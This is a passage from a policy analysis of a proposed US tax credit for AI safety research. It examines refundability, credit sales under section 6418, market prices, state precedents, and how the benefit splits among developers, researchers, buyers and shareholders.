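Refundable credits have another advantage under the global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021 and many have since adopted. The tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% tax on its profits in a country, that country or another can collect a top-up tax to bring the rate to 15%.

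The rules count a nonrefundable credit as a reduction in tax. But if the law requires the government to pay out a credit within four years, the rules treat it like a grant and add it to the group's income. This makes a large difference to the calculated tax rate, as the next table shows for a group with $1 billion of US profit taxed at 21% and a $100 million safety credit. The table ignores the rules' allowance for payroll and physical assets.

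| Millions of dollars | Nonrefundable credit | Credit refundable within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Tax | 110 | 210 |
| Tax rate | 11.0% | 19.1% |
| Top-up tax | 40 | 0 |

With the nonrefundable credit, the group could lose $40 million of its $100 million benefit to foreign governments, even though the US government gives up the same amount either way. The two credits are treated differently because the government must pay a refundable credit in cash even if the company owes no tax, so it works more like spending than a tax cut. The four-year limit stops governments from calling a credit refundable while delaying payment indefinitely. France's delayed refund fits within the limit.

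This rule matters little to a developer while it makes losses, because the top-up tax applies only to profits. It matters to groups like Alphabet and Microsoft, and to newly profitable developers that start using carried-forward credits.

In January 2026 the countries that negotiated the global minimum tax agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement with the United States. It exempts groups with a US parent from the two top-up taxes that one country can charge on profits in another. The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later and applies in each country once that country puts it into law. A temporary rule had protected US profits from one of those taxes. Congress therefore no longer needs to make a safety credit refundable to stop foreign governments from taking back part of Alphabet's benefit.

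The exemption does not cover foreign-owned groups, so the US subsidiary of a European or Asian developer could still lose part of a nonrefundable credit. The 2026 agreement reduces that risk by letting all groups treat some research and production credits more favourably, up to a cap based on payroll or physical assets. US groups are still liable for the minimum taxes that other countries charge on profits made there. The UK's minimum tax applies to Google's UK profits, for example, so the UK credit's refundability still protects its value to Google.

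## Letting developers sell their credits

A developer with no tax to offset could also turn a credit into cash by selling it to a company that owes tax, but federal law generally doesn't let companies sell tax benefits, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) notes. In 2022 Congress made an exception for clean-energy credits in section 6418 of the tax code. A safety credit could use the same rules, though its buyers would face some risks that buyers of wind and solar credits do not.

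### A sale under section 6418

Section 6418 originally covered 11 credits. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Transfer of certain credits* show that Congress added a twelfth in 2025, and it could add a safety credit the same way. The IRS's *Elective pay and transferability frequently asked questions* sets out the procedure, which for a safety credit would look like this:

1. The developer does the research and keeps records showing that it qualifies.
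2. It registers the credit with the IRS and receives a registration number.
3. It finds an unrelated buyer and agrees on a price, which the buyer must pay in cash.
4. It gives the buyer the number and supporting documents, and the two complete a statement of how much credit they are transferring and for how much money.
5. Both attach the statement to their tax returns. The seller must file on time and cannot reverse its choice.

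The developer can sell part of the credit or split it among several buyers. Buyers cannot resell it, so brokers can match developers with buyers, but dealers cannot hold credits for resale.

Companies are generally related only if one owns more than half of the other or they share a majority owner. Google and Amazon could therefore buy credits from Anthropic, and Microsoft could buy them from OpenAI, even though their stakes are too small to file joint tax returns with the developers.

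The U.S. Code lets a company sell only credits it earned in the current tax year, so SpaceX could not sell the $3.6 billion of credits it has carried over even if Congress made the research credit transferable. A developer that finds no buyer before its filing deadline has to carry the credit forward and can never sell it. Section 6418 also excludes tax-exempt bodies, so nonprofit evaluators such as METR cannot sell credits at all and would need elective pay instead.

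The cash is not taxable income for the seller, and the buyer cannot deduct it. At 93 cents on the dollar, the developer in the running example receives $93 million for its $100 million credit. The buyer's tax falls by $100 million, so the buyer gains $7 million. The developer's effective credit rate is 23.25% before fees.

A company that owes some tax usually does better to sell only the part of a credit it cannot use. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Credit Transfers and Direct Payments* (2024) gives the example of a firm that owes $4,000 and has a $7,000 credit. The firm sells the whole credit for $6,000, pays its tax and ends up with $2,000. If it instead used $4,000 of the credit to cover its tax and sold the other $3,000 at the same price per dollar, it would end up with about $2,570.

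### Who pays if the credit shrinks

If the IRS later decides that a credit was too large, it collects the excess from the buyer, plus the same 20% penalty as for an excess refund. If a developer sold a $100 million credit and the IRS rejected $30 million of it, the buyer would owe up to $36 million, although it had paid the developer $27.9 million for that part.

The result changes if the seller has kept some of the credit. In an example from the federal regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company keeps $25 of credit and sells $75 for $67.50. The IRS then cuts the total by $40. The seller loses its entire $25 first, and the buyer loses the remaining $15. The $13.50 that the buyer paid for that $15 of credit loses its special tax treatment, so the seller may owe tax on it.

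A developer could use this rule to reassure buyers. If it sold $70 million of its credit and kept $30 million, the buyer would lose nothing unless the IRS rejected more than $30 million. But the developer would have to carry the $30 million forward. If used in year 5, that part would be worth about $18.6 million, compared with $27.9 million from a sale.

Some energy credits are also subject to recapture, meaning the government takes back part of the credit if, for example, the owner sells the project within five years. The credit's buyer pays for this too, even though the seller controls the project, so contracts often require the seller to compensate the buyer, as Baker Tilly's *Inflation Reduction Act energy tax credits* explains.

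This would be a poor rule for a safety credit with conditions attached. If a developer abandoned its Responsible Scaling Policy two years after selling a credit, the IRS would bill the buyer, perhaps a bank or retailer with no influence over the developer's policies. Congress could instead make the developer repay the credit, which would penalize the company that broke its commitment and lead buyers to pay more for credits.

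### What credits sell for

The IRS does not publish the prices of federal credits. Most of the available figures come from Crux, a broker that earns money when credits are sold. According to Crux (2025), its data cover deals that companies completed on its platform or reported to it. The table shows Crux's averages, from Deterding (2026) in *Crux's 2025 Market Intelligence Report* and from Crux (2026), and an official price range for state tax benefits in New Jersey.

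| What companies sold | Period | Cents per dollar | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power credits | 2025 | 96.2 | Broker |
| Production credits from investment-grade sellers | Second half of 2025 | 94.0 | Broker |
| Investment credits from investment-grade sellers | Second half of 2025 | 93.1 | Broker |
| 2025 investment credits, all sellers | Early 2026 | 90.9 | Broker |
| Clean fuel credits | 2025 | 90.8 | Broker |
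| 2026 investment credits, all sellers | Early 2026 | 89.5 | Broker |
| New Jersey research credits and losses | 2026 | 88–94 | State agency |

An investment credit is a share of what a project cost to build, while a production credit depends on how much the project produces. Production credits tend to sell for more because most carry no risk of recapture and a meter can confirm the amount. Clean fuel credits are newer and harder to verify, so they sell for less. Investment-grade sellers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, can more credibly promise to compensate a buyer. In the first half of 2025 they received about 94 cents per dollar of credit, compared with about 91 cents for other sellers, according to Crux figures in Latitude Media's *How is the transferable tax credit market evolving under Trump*.

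Prices also depend on how much tax potential buyers owe. Crux estimates that the 2025 tax law cut corporate tax bills by 20% to 30%. Average prices for credits from investment-grade sellers fell by only about a cent, but sales fell much further. Crux data in PV Tech's *US clean energy tax credit transfers up to US$21 billion* (2026) imply that sales dropped from $24 billion in the first half of 2025 to $17.7 billion in the second. Sellers that needed cash accepted lower prices, while many others waited. Sales recovered to $21 billion in the first half of 2026.

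A single $100 million safety credit would hardly affect a market of this size, but research credits could if Congress let companies sell those too. Companies fail to use about 44% of their research credits in the first year, which is perhaps $16 billion a year at the credit's current cost. Safety credits would have to compete with these unused credits for the same buyers.

The timing of a sale matters almost as much as the price. Buyers can count credits they plan to purchase when they calculate their quarterly tax payments, so they may be willing to pay during the year. A developer that sold each quarter's credit soon after the quarter ended would wait about three months for its money on average. At a 10% discount rate, its $93 million would be worth $90.8 million, almost the same as a full refund paid a year after the spending. If it waited until the middle of the following year to sell,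 the money would be worth $84.5 million.

ARI's condition that a developer spend more than it did the previous year would make it hard to sell credits early. Until spending passed the previous year's total, a buyer could not be sure there would be any credit to buy.

### Leases in the 1980s

Congress had tried a broader market in tax benefits in 1981, when it let companies transfer the tax benefits of new equipment through "safe-harbor leases". The tax authorities had to accept these as leases even if they had no business purpose other than transferring tax benefits.

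Suppose a loss-making airline bought a $10 million plane. A profitable company would "buy" the plane from it for $2 million in cash and an $8 million IOU, then lease it back for rent equal to the payments on the IOU, so only the $2 million would change hands. The airline would keep using the plane and could take it back for a token sum at the end of the lease. The profitable company would receive the investment tax credit and the depreciation deductions.

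The leases got money to companies with no tax to offset. Ford, which was losing money, sold tax benefits to IBM. But the public mostly noticed the buyers. General Electric used the leases to eliminate its 1981 tax bill, and critics in both parties attacked the program as a giveaway to profitable companies. Congress restricted the leases in 1982 and ended them after 1983.

Section 6418 is simpler because the buyer purchases the credit directly, without becoming the nominal owner of a plane. Buyers are still subject to the annual cap on business credits, so a large company cannot use purchased credits to cancel its whole tax bill. But if Google bought OpenAI's safety credit, many voters might object for the same reason they objected to General Electric's leases.

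### Investment partnerships

Before 2022, energy developers usually transferred their credits by forming a partnership with an investor that owed tax. The investor provided cash in return for a share of the project's ownership, income, credits and depreciation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ARRA Section 1603 Grants in Lieu of Tax Credits for Renewable Energy*. In a typical deal, the investor took 99% of the tax benefits until it had earned an agreed return, after which its share fell to about 5%.

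These partnerships were expensive to set up, with transaction costs of up to 15% of the credits' value, according to Resources for the Future's *Considerations for Transferability of Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022). Few investors had enough suitable income and expertise. Linowes (2018), writing for a Texas think tank opposed to wind subsidies, named JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Alphabet and Facebook among them.

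The investors sometimes improved the projects. A study described by Knowledge at Wharton found that projects with such investors generated more energy relative to their capacity, although the investors also raised operating costs and left developers with less flexibility. Wind farm investors have a reason to keep the turbines running because their production credits depend on output. A safety credit would instead depend on spending, so an investor would check the developer's accounts but have little reason to care whether the research was good.

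OpenAI's structure before its 2025 restructuring might have moved tax benefits to investors in a similar way. From 2019, investors put money into a limited partnership that later became a limited liability company. If tax law treated it as a partnership, a profitable member such as Microsoft could have used its share of the losses and research credits immediately.

Public accounts do not show whether this happened. Microsoft has reported a share of OpenAI's losses, but accounting rules require that for many large minority stakes, including stakes in corporations. An investor could also have held its stake through a separate corporation, where the losses would have stayed. Since the restructuring, OpenAI's main business has been a corporation, so it keeps any new credits until it uses them or the law lets it sell them.

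### Wind farms offered a choice of cash

Developers depended on a small group of investors for this kind of financing, and more than half of those firms left the market during the 2008 financial crisis. In response, Congress let wind developers choose between the usual production credit, spread over ten years, and an immediate cash grant of 30% of their investment costs.

Johnston (2019) used this choice to estimate what a nonrefundable credit was worth to wind developers. According to *Investment versus Output Subsidies* (Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney, 2022), Johnston found that developers valued a dollar of credit at 85 cents. At that value, a 25% safety credit would have an effective rate of 21.25%.

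Aldy and colleagues dispute Johnston's assumption that the type of subsidy did not affect how much power a wind farm produced. They found that farms with the cash grant produced 10% to 12% less than they would have with the production credit, which developers earn on each unit of output. The 85-cent figure may therefore reflect differences in production as well as the difficulty of using the credit.

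The figure also comes from the period of expensive partnerships, so a developer selling under section 6418 might do better. But cash grants did not lead to many new wind farms either. Aldy and colleagues estimate that only 3% of grant recipients needed the grant to be profitable.

### State programs for technology companies

Several states already help loss-making technology companies turn research credits into cash. These programs resemble a safety credit more than the market for energy tax credits does, because they cover research by companies that often have no factory or power plant to inspect.

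| State | What a company can do | Price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Sell state research credits and losses to a profitable company | At least 80 cents, usually 88–94 | $75 million a year for the program and $20 million over a company's lifetime |
| Pennsylvania | Sell state research credits to another taxpayer | Whatever the two agree | The buyer can offset up to 75% of its tax and cannot carry the credit forward |
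| Connecticut | Exchange research credits with the state for cash | 65 cents for most companies | Only small companies qualify, for up to $1.5 million a year each |

New Jersey's program dates from 1999. The state's Economic Development Authority (NJEDA) decides which companies qualify. The rules in NJEDA's *Technology Business Tax Certificate Transfer (NOL) Program* exclude companies with more than 224 employees, an operating profit in either of the last two years, or a profitable parent. Google therefore could not sell credits through a small subsidiary. The usual price range comes from NJEDA's *Technology Business Tax Certificate Transfer (NOL) Program at a Glance* (2026).

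Suppose a small laboratory in New Jersey sells $1 million of state tax benefits for 90 cents on the dollar. It receives $900,000 and pays the state a $10,000 fee. It may have to wait for the money, since companies that applied by June 30, 2026 have until April 2027 to complete their sales. If it leaves the state within five years, it has to repay some of the benefit. According to NJEDA's *The Technology Business Tax Certificate Transfer Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a company that leaves in the second year repays 80% of the face value, or $800,000 here. The laboratory makes this repayment, so the buyer does not have to worry about whether the laboratory moves.

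New Jersey also requires a company to have a patent, a pending patent application, a registered copyright or an exclusive license for its main technology. A federal safety credit should not copy that requirement, because it would exclude laboratories that publish their methods for anyone to use, as ARI wants developers to do.

By 2013, the state had approved $770 million of benefits for more than 490 businesses, according to GlobeSt's *EDA Awards $60M in Tax Credits to Tech Cos* (2013). That year's 54 companies could expect an average of $1.1 million each. Most of the recent sellers have been life-science or drug companies, according to the NJTechWeekly opinion piece *If You Have Intellectual Property, But No Profits Yet*, which gives the utility PSE&G as an example of a buyer.

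NJEDA later released a study that attributed $28.1 billion of economic impact to the program (Trade and Industry Development, *NJEDA’s NOL Program Generated $28.1 Billion in Economic Impact*, 2025). That is probably more than $15 for every dollar of tax benefits sold, and it is hard to believe that the program caused all of it, since some of the companies would have survived and grown without it. The results do show that small technology companies can find buyers for their tax benefits year after year.

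With Connecticut's exchange, a company doesn't have to find a buyer or pay a broker, and it knows the price in advance. But 65 cents per dollar of credit is well below what New Jersey companies get in the market. At that price, a 25% federal credit would have an effective rate of 16.25% if the cash arrived immediately, only slightly better than a carryforward used in year 5. The government would keep the 35-cent discount, whereas in a private sale the discount goes to the buyer.

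### Why a safety credit might sell for less

A credit for safety research would be harder for a buyer to verify than a solar credit, because a buyer can have solar panels inspected. The evidence of safety research consists of staff records, computing logs and unpublished results, and the developer may also use the same engineers and chips for commercial products. The buyer would have to judge whether the IRS will accept the developer's division of costs between safety research and commercial work, probably years before an audit.

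Unclear definitions would make the credits harder to sell. Lawyers have filled some gaps in the rules for the energy market, where S&P Global (2026) describes law firms writing opinions on whether a company has prohibited foreign ties, so that sales can go ahead before the Treasury finishes its regulations. Lawyers could write similar opinions on what counts as safety research, but these would not bind the IRS.

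The next table estimates how audit risk could affect the price. It assumes the buyer cannot recover any losses from the developer, pays the 20% penalty on any credit the IRS rejects, and still wants to make 7 cents per dollar on average.

| Share of the credit the buyer expects to lose | Price per dollar | Effective rate of a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 cents | 23.3% |
| 3.2%, the latest UK error rate for large companies | 89 cents | 22.3% |
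| 10% | 81 cents | 20.3% |
| 20% | 69 cents | 17.3% |

Even at the lowest of these prices, the developer would do better to sell the credit than to wait and use it in year 5, which would be worth 62 cents per dollar today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting would be better for the developer only if the buyer expected to lose at least about a quarter of the credit. A developer with a long backlog of credits might accept a much lower price.

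A promise of compensation would raise the price if buyers believed it. Google's promise would be worth more than one from a company losing $10 billion a quarter, which may need new investors to stay in business until the audit. A small laboratory might need to buy insurance, and the premiums and legal fees could use up much of a $1 million credit. Laboratories could reduce these costs by selling their credits together under a standard contract.

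New Jersey's prices suggest that credits can sell without a large discount even when there is no physical asset behind them. The state's tax division determines the value of the credits and losses before the sale, and the seller is responsible for repayment if it leaves the state. A federal agency could similarly approve the research program in advance, and Congress could have the IRS collect any excess from the developer first. But buyers would then have less reason to check the claim, and the IRS would lose a free outside review.

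### Selling to a competitor

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are natural buyers because they owe a lot of tax and understand AI research. At 93 cents per dollar of credit, Alphabet would make $7 million by buying a $100 million credit from OpenAI. That amount is trivial for either company, but Alphabet might ask to examine the research before paying. ARI's plan would let developers redact sensitive findings from their publications, but a careful buyer may want to see those findings.

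Developers could avoid this by hiring an independent reviewer to examine the research and give the buyer only a report on whether it qualifies. Congress could also bar frontier developers from buying safety credits. The law already bars sales of some credits to certain foreign entities, according to PolicyRisk's summary of section 6418. Excluding frontier developers would still leave many buyers. Crux estimates that 243 of the 1,000 largest US companies invested in energy tax credits in the first nine months of 2025.

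A developer that sells its credit to one of its investors could also hide the real price in their other dealings. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. One of them could pay 99 cents per dollar of Anthropic's credit and recover the extra 6 cents by charging more for computing, or underpay for the credit and charge less for computing. The cash-only rule forbids paying for the credit with computing time, but such a side arrangement could be hard to detect.

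The IRS would learn the names of both parties, the amount of credit and the price from the statement attached to their tax returns. The public would not. Congress could require the Treasury to publish the following for each sale of a safety credit:

- the seller, the buyer, the amount of credit and the cash price;
- a short description of the research;
- any ownership stake or large computing contract between the two companies;
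- any later reduction of the credit, and who paid for it.

The credit for energy factories already comes with some of this disclosure. Publishing prices as well would give legislators official figures to use instead of a broker's. Legislators would need to interpret the prices carefully, because a low one could mean that buyers doubted the research or that they doubted the developer would stay in business long enough to compensate them.

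## Working out who captures the credit

A developer that sells a $100 million credit for $93 million passes $7 million of the benefit to the buyer. It may pass on more to its researchers if other developers are bidding for them and it has to raise salaries to keep them. Economists call the final division of the money the incidence of the credit, and those who benefit can be very different from the companies that filed a claim. Estimating incidence starts with what each claimant receives.

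### What five claimants receive

The table shows what a $100 million credit, earned on $400 million of safety research, is worth to each type of claimant at the time of the spending. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Claimant | Carryforward | Present payroll offset | Uncapped payroll offset | Cash | Sale at 93 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
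| Developer near break-even | 62 | 62 | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| Heavy loss-maker | 33 | 33 | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| Pre-revenue startup | 16 | 16 | 50 | 91 | 91 |
| Tax-exempt body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 if the law includes it | 0 |

The figures use a 10% discount rate and ignore fees, audits and any loss of research deductions. The other assumptions are:

- The profitable group owes enough tax to use the credit immediately, so it has no reason to sell it.
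- The developer near break-even uses its carryforward in year 5: 100 ÷ 1.1⁵ = 62.
- The heavy loss-maker has a 70% chance of using its carryforward in year 8 and otherwise never uses it: 0.7 × 100 ÷ 1.1⁸ = 33.
- The startup has a 50% chance of closing after five years and otherwise uses its carryforward in year 12: 0.5 × 100 ÷ 1.1¹² = 16.
- The two developers have too much revenue for the present payroll offset. The startup's interest income would probably disqualify it too, and even if it qualified, the $500,000 cap would limit its gain to less than $400,000.
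- Without a cap, the two developers have the same staff and pay as in the earlier payroll example, 5,000 people on $600,000, so the credit is worth 86. The startup has 500 staff on the same pay and saves about $10 million a year. Five years of that are worth 38, and a 50% chance of five more adds 12.
- Cash arrives a year after the spending: 100 ÷ 1.1 = 91.
- Sellers wait three months for their money on average: 93 ÷ 1.1^0.25 = 91.

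A nonprofit evaluator would spend far less than $400 million, so the last row shows only which designs could reach it.

The profitable group gets the full $100 million under every design, including the plain nonrefundable credit in the carryforward column, because it never has to carry anything forward. With a carryforward, its loss-making rivals get a fraction of that, years later. If Google and OpenAI each ran the same $400 million program, it would cost Google $300 million after the credit and OpenAI $367 million. OpenAI's cost may be even higher, because companies in a similar tax position have used few of their credits.

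Coughter, summarizing recent research for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reports that young, innovative companies with losses get a third less value from the existing research credit than the national average. That gap is smaller than the one in the table, but the national average includes many other companies that cannot use all their credits, while the table compares loss-makers with one that can use all of its credits.

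### How much reaches researchers' pay

When a credit makes safety researchers cheaper to employ, developers try to hire more of them. If few are available, developers mostly bid up pay. The split between more hiring and higher pay depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when the cost of a researcher falls by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%.

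Share of the credit passed into pay = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, researchers' share of the credit is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. For example, if a credit is worth 3% of pay and pay rises by 2%, the number of available researchers grows by 1%. Employers pay 2% more but get 3% back, so their cost falls by 1% and they want 1% more researchers, which matches the increase in supply. Researchers therefore gain two of the credit's three percentage points.

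The next table applies the same reasoning to a 25% credit that every employer can use immediately. It keeps the demand elasticity at 1 and treats the whole research budget as pay.

| Supply elasticity | Share passed into pay | Rise in pay | Rise in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no one else can do the work) | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 21% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 12% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 33% |

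Developers' spending before the credit is deducted rises by 33% in every row. A government that judged the credit by reported spending would therefore consider it equally successful whether developers hired a third more researchers or paid their existing ones a third more.

The earlier estimate that an immediate credit would bring $62 million of extra safety research assumed constant pay and a demand elasticity of 0.5. If the supply elasticity is also 0.5, half of the credit goes into higher pay, and the extra research falls to about $30 million, measured at the old salaries.

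### The evidence on scientists' wages

The best-known evidence for this effect is Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which used US survey data on the pay of scientific staff. Goolsbee argued that much of any extra government money would go into higher pay, because most research spending is salaries and the number of scientists grows slowly. Federal research spending did raise wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defense. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, saw no such gains.

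Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Correcting for that would reduce the $62 million estimate to between $41 million and $48 million. But Goolsbee studied direct federal spending, much of it on large defense programs that hired from a narrow group of specialists. A tax credit might raise pay less if developers can hire from a wider group, or just as much if they all want the same few hundred people.

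Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, accepts the risk but points out that the supply of researchers is unlikely to be completely fixed, particularly when immigration can add to it. The supply can still be hard to expand in the short run. He also explains why studies of individual companies might miss the problem. They compare subsidized companies with others in the same year, so a pay rise that affects all of them drops out of the comparison.

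Studies since Goolsbee's have found that some of the money reaches staff, though they disagree on how:

- Wolff and Reinthaler found that research subsidies in rich countries raised spending more than they raised research employment. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reads this as a possible sign of higher average pay.
- Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch incentive between 1997 and 2004. When the share of a researcher's wage that the scheme covered rose by 10%, the wage rose by about 2% at first and 2.4% in the long run.
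- Tavakoli (2024), in *R&D Expenditures, Rents, and Wage Inequality*, a draft, examined companies near the edge of eligibility for Canada's higher credit rate. At research-intensive companies, a 10% increase in the spending eligible for that rate raised existing workers' annual earnings by 0.7%. Highly skilled workers gained 1.6%, while low-skilled workers gained nothing.

The Dutch and Canadian results differ from Goolsbee's because they show companies sharing their gains with staff, which can happen even when researchers are easy to find. Tavakoli found that long-serving workers gained most, perhaps because their knowledge of the company makes them hard to replace.

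Howell and Brown found a related pattern among small companies that won research grants from the US Department of Energy. According to IZA, a labor economics institute, employees of companies short of cash often accept low pay at first and receive more when money arrives. A small safety laboratory might use part of its first refund to make up for its staff's earlier low pay. Howell and Brown expect large companies with ample funds to behave differently, so their result is weak evidence about OpenAI.

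Other evidence suggests that higher pay does not absorb the whole benefit. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) compared UK companies on either side of a size limit for more generous tax relief. The relief increased both spending and patents for up to seven years, and companies working on similar technology also innovated more. If the relief had only raised salaries, patents would not have increased. But the gains came mainly from companies short of finance, and some of the subsidized companies could have hired researchers away from others, which would not work for a credit given to every developer at once.

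### The supply of researchers and computing power

There seems to be no published estimate of the supply elasticity of AI safety researchers, so a drafter has to use estimates from similar markets. In *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, Lehr (2026) estimated that a listed US company that cut inventors' pay by 10% would lose about 26% of them, a supply elasticity of about 2.6. For companies with large research staffs, the elasticity was only about 1.5, which means 40% of a credit would go to higher pay if the demand elasticity is 1.

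Both figures describe a single employer, which can attract people from its rivals. When every developer gets the same credit, their offers to each other's staff largely cancel out, and the total number of researchers grows only if people enter the field. The elasticity should therefore be lower for the whole market than for one company.

A supply elasticity of 0.5 seems reasonable for experienced safety researchers over a year or two. Over a longer period it could be 1.5 or more, because machine learning engineers can retrain, universities can produce more graduates and people can immigrate. Developers can also add to safety research quickly by moving their own engineers from building stronger models to testing them, though they then have to decide whether to replace those engineers.

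Large employers may also hold pay down. Lehr argues that a company facing limited competition for its inventors hires fewer of them, because attracting one more would mean raising pay for the rest. In 2010 the US Department of Justice acted against Apple, Adobe, Intel and Google over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. If frontier developers have similar power over safety researchers' pay, some of the pay rise from a credit would bring it closer to what their work is worth.

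Computing power is easier to expand. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that companies can accumulate physical capital in response to a price change more easily than they can find researchers. Short-run supply can still be tight, as Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show. But safety experiments can use the same chips as a developer's other work, and a $400 million safety budget is only about 2% of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, so a safety credit would hardly affect chip prices across the industry.

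This example assumes that the supply of computing power for safety work has an elasticity of 10, and that the developer splits its $400 million evenly between researchers and computing. It treats the two markets separately, with a demand elasticity of 1 in each. Of a $100 million cash credit, researchers gain roughly $33 million, or two thirds of the $50 million earned on their pay. Chip and cloud companies gain about $5 million, or one eleventh of the $50 million earned on computing, and the developer keeps about $62 million. A laboratory that spends 85% of its budget on rented computing would pass about $10 million to researchers and $8 million to the computing companies.

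### Employers that pay more and receive less

Higher pay affects every employer in the market, including those that get little or no credit. Goolsbee made this point about computer manufacturers, which had to match the salaries that federally funded employers paid electrical engineers. Government funding could therefore reduce research at companies it did not support.

A nonrefundable safety credit could have the same effect on developers with losses. Suppose profitable groups employ half of all safety researchers and value the credit at the full 25%. Developers with heavy losses employ the other half and value it at 8.2%, the effective rate implied by the $33 million in the first table. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, researchers' pay rises by about 14%. After the credit, a researcher costs the profitable groups 15% less than before but costs the loss-making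 developers 4% more.

The loss-makers would then do about 4% less safety research than if Congress had passed no credit, while the profitable groups would do 17% more. With a supply elasticity of 1.5, the loss-makers' cost would fall by about 1%, which would give them almost no reason to expand. Total safety research would rise in both cases, but most or all of the increase would be at companies that owe tax, regardless of whose models need the most work.

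Nonprofit evaluators have the most to lose. If every other employer received the full 25% immediately, the same elasticities imply that pay would rise by 21%. An evaluator with a fixed budget for 50 researchers could then afford only 41. Including evaluators in the cash design, or giving them grants, would protect them from this pay rise.

### Shareholders and customers

Whatever part of the credit the developer keeps goes to its shareholders unless it does more research or cuts its prices. Shareholders can benefit even if a company with losses pays no dividend. If OpenAI receives a $100 million refund for work it had already planned, it can sell $100 million less stock in its next funding round, and the existing owners keep a slightly larger share of the company. Those owners include employees with stock, outside investors and a charitable foundation.

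Tavakoli found that research-intensive companies became more profitable after receiving Canada's higher credit. Balsmeier and colleagues found that research credits in California increased companies' stock market value and the gap between their prices and costs. According to Fornaro, those companies also made more use of patents that block competitors, and fewer new competitors entered their markets. ARI's requirement to publish research would make it harder for developers to gain in this way from a safety credit, unless they redacted the useful parts.

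Customers could benefit from safer models, or from having to do less safety work themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies competing businesses, each of which can also pay to make the AI safer for its own use. The developer's safety work benefits all of them, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little in safety.

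Subsidizing the developer does not always solve this problem. If customers already pay for their own safety training, Tsoy's equations imply that they cut it back by as much as the developer adds. The final products are no safer, and the customers save money. The subsidy increases total safety only once the developer does enough that its customers stop investing in safety themselves. Tsoy's model covers ordinary failures such as toxic output or bad advice. It leaves out catastrophic risks, which a travel agency or bank using the developer's AI could do little about.

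### Credit buyers, brokers and acquirers

If a developer sells a $100 million credit at 93 cents on the dollar, the buyer keeps $7 million. If the developer also pays brokers, lawyers and insurers $3 million, $10 million of public money goes to companies that do no safety research. Under the cash design, the developer would receive all $100 million, though it might wait longer and pay a lender in the meantime.

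A profitable company can also get the benefit of a credit by buying the laboratory that earns it. McShane and Sevilir (2023), in *R&D Tax Credits and the Acquisition of Startups*, found that established companies eligible for research credits bought more venture-backed startups, but found no such effect for other startups. The sample covered 3,587 firms between 1990 and 2015, according to ITIF's *Acquisition of Start-Ups Helps Support Their R&D Activities* (2023). McShane and Sevilir suggest that startups usually lack the taxable income to use credits, but an established company can use them and fund the startup's research.

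In the earlier example of a $2 billion merger, the buyer needed seven years to use the $100 million credit it acquired from a laboratory with no old losses. Those tax savings would be worth about $72 million at a 10% discount rate. On the assumptions in the first table, the credit would be worth only $16 million to the laboratory on its own. The $56 million difference goes to the laboratory's shareholders if several profitable groups bid for the laboratory, and to the buyer if there is only one serious offer.

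Future credits are a stronger reason to sell, because the ownership limits do not apply to them. A laboratory that spends $40 million a year earns an annual credit of $10 million. A profitable owner can use all of it immediately, while the laboratory might value it at $1.6 million. A nonrefundable credit would therefore encourage independent safety laboratories to sell to the companies whose models they might otherwise criticize. If the credit were paid in cash, it would be worth nearly as much to the laboratory as to a buyer.

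### Planned and additional research

The government gets little for its money when a credit pays for research the developer would have done anyway. In the earlier estimate, an immediate 25% credit raised a $400 million safety budget by about $62 million, with pay held constant. The developer would earn a credit of $115.5 million, of which $100 million would pay for planned work and $15.5 million for additional work. The government would spend $1.87 for each extra dollar of safety research.

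If pay also rises, with a supply elasticity of 0.5, the credit costs $124 million and brings $30 million of extra research, valued at the old salaries. That is a little over $4 of credit for each dollar of extra research. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) studied 19 rich countries in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* and found that research incentives are much less effective for large and research-intensive companies, and frontier developers are both.

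Paying only for increases in spending would avoid much of this cost but would also change who benefits. The next table compares, in millions of dollars, four developers that each spend $400 million this year.

| Developer | Spending last year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady safety program | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Growing program | 300 | 100 | 25 |
| Program recovering from cuts | 200 | 100 | 50 |
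| New program | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The credit for increased spending gives the full amount to a developer that neglected safety until this year and nothing to the developer that has consistently spent the most on it. ARI's condition that spending must rise would also deny the steady developer its credit on total spending.

Growth is not a reliable sign of additional work either. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was almost two and a half times its 2024 level. A safety budget that grew at the same rate to reach $400 million would have been about $163 million the year before. A credit on the increase would pay the developer $59 million even if it had already planned all of that growth. Higher salaries would also count as growth, so a developer that gave every researcher a 5% raise would pass ARI's test without running any more experiments.

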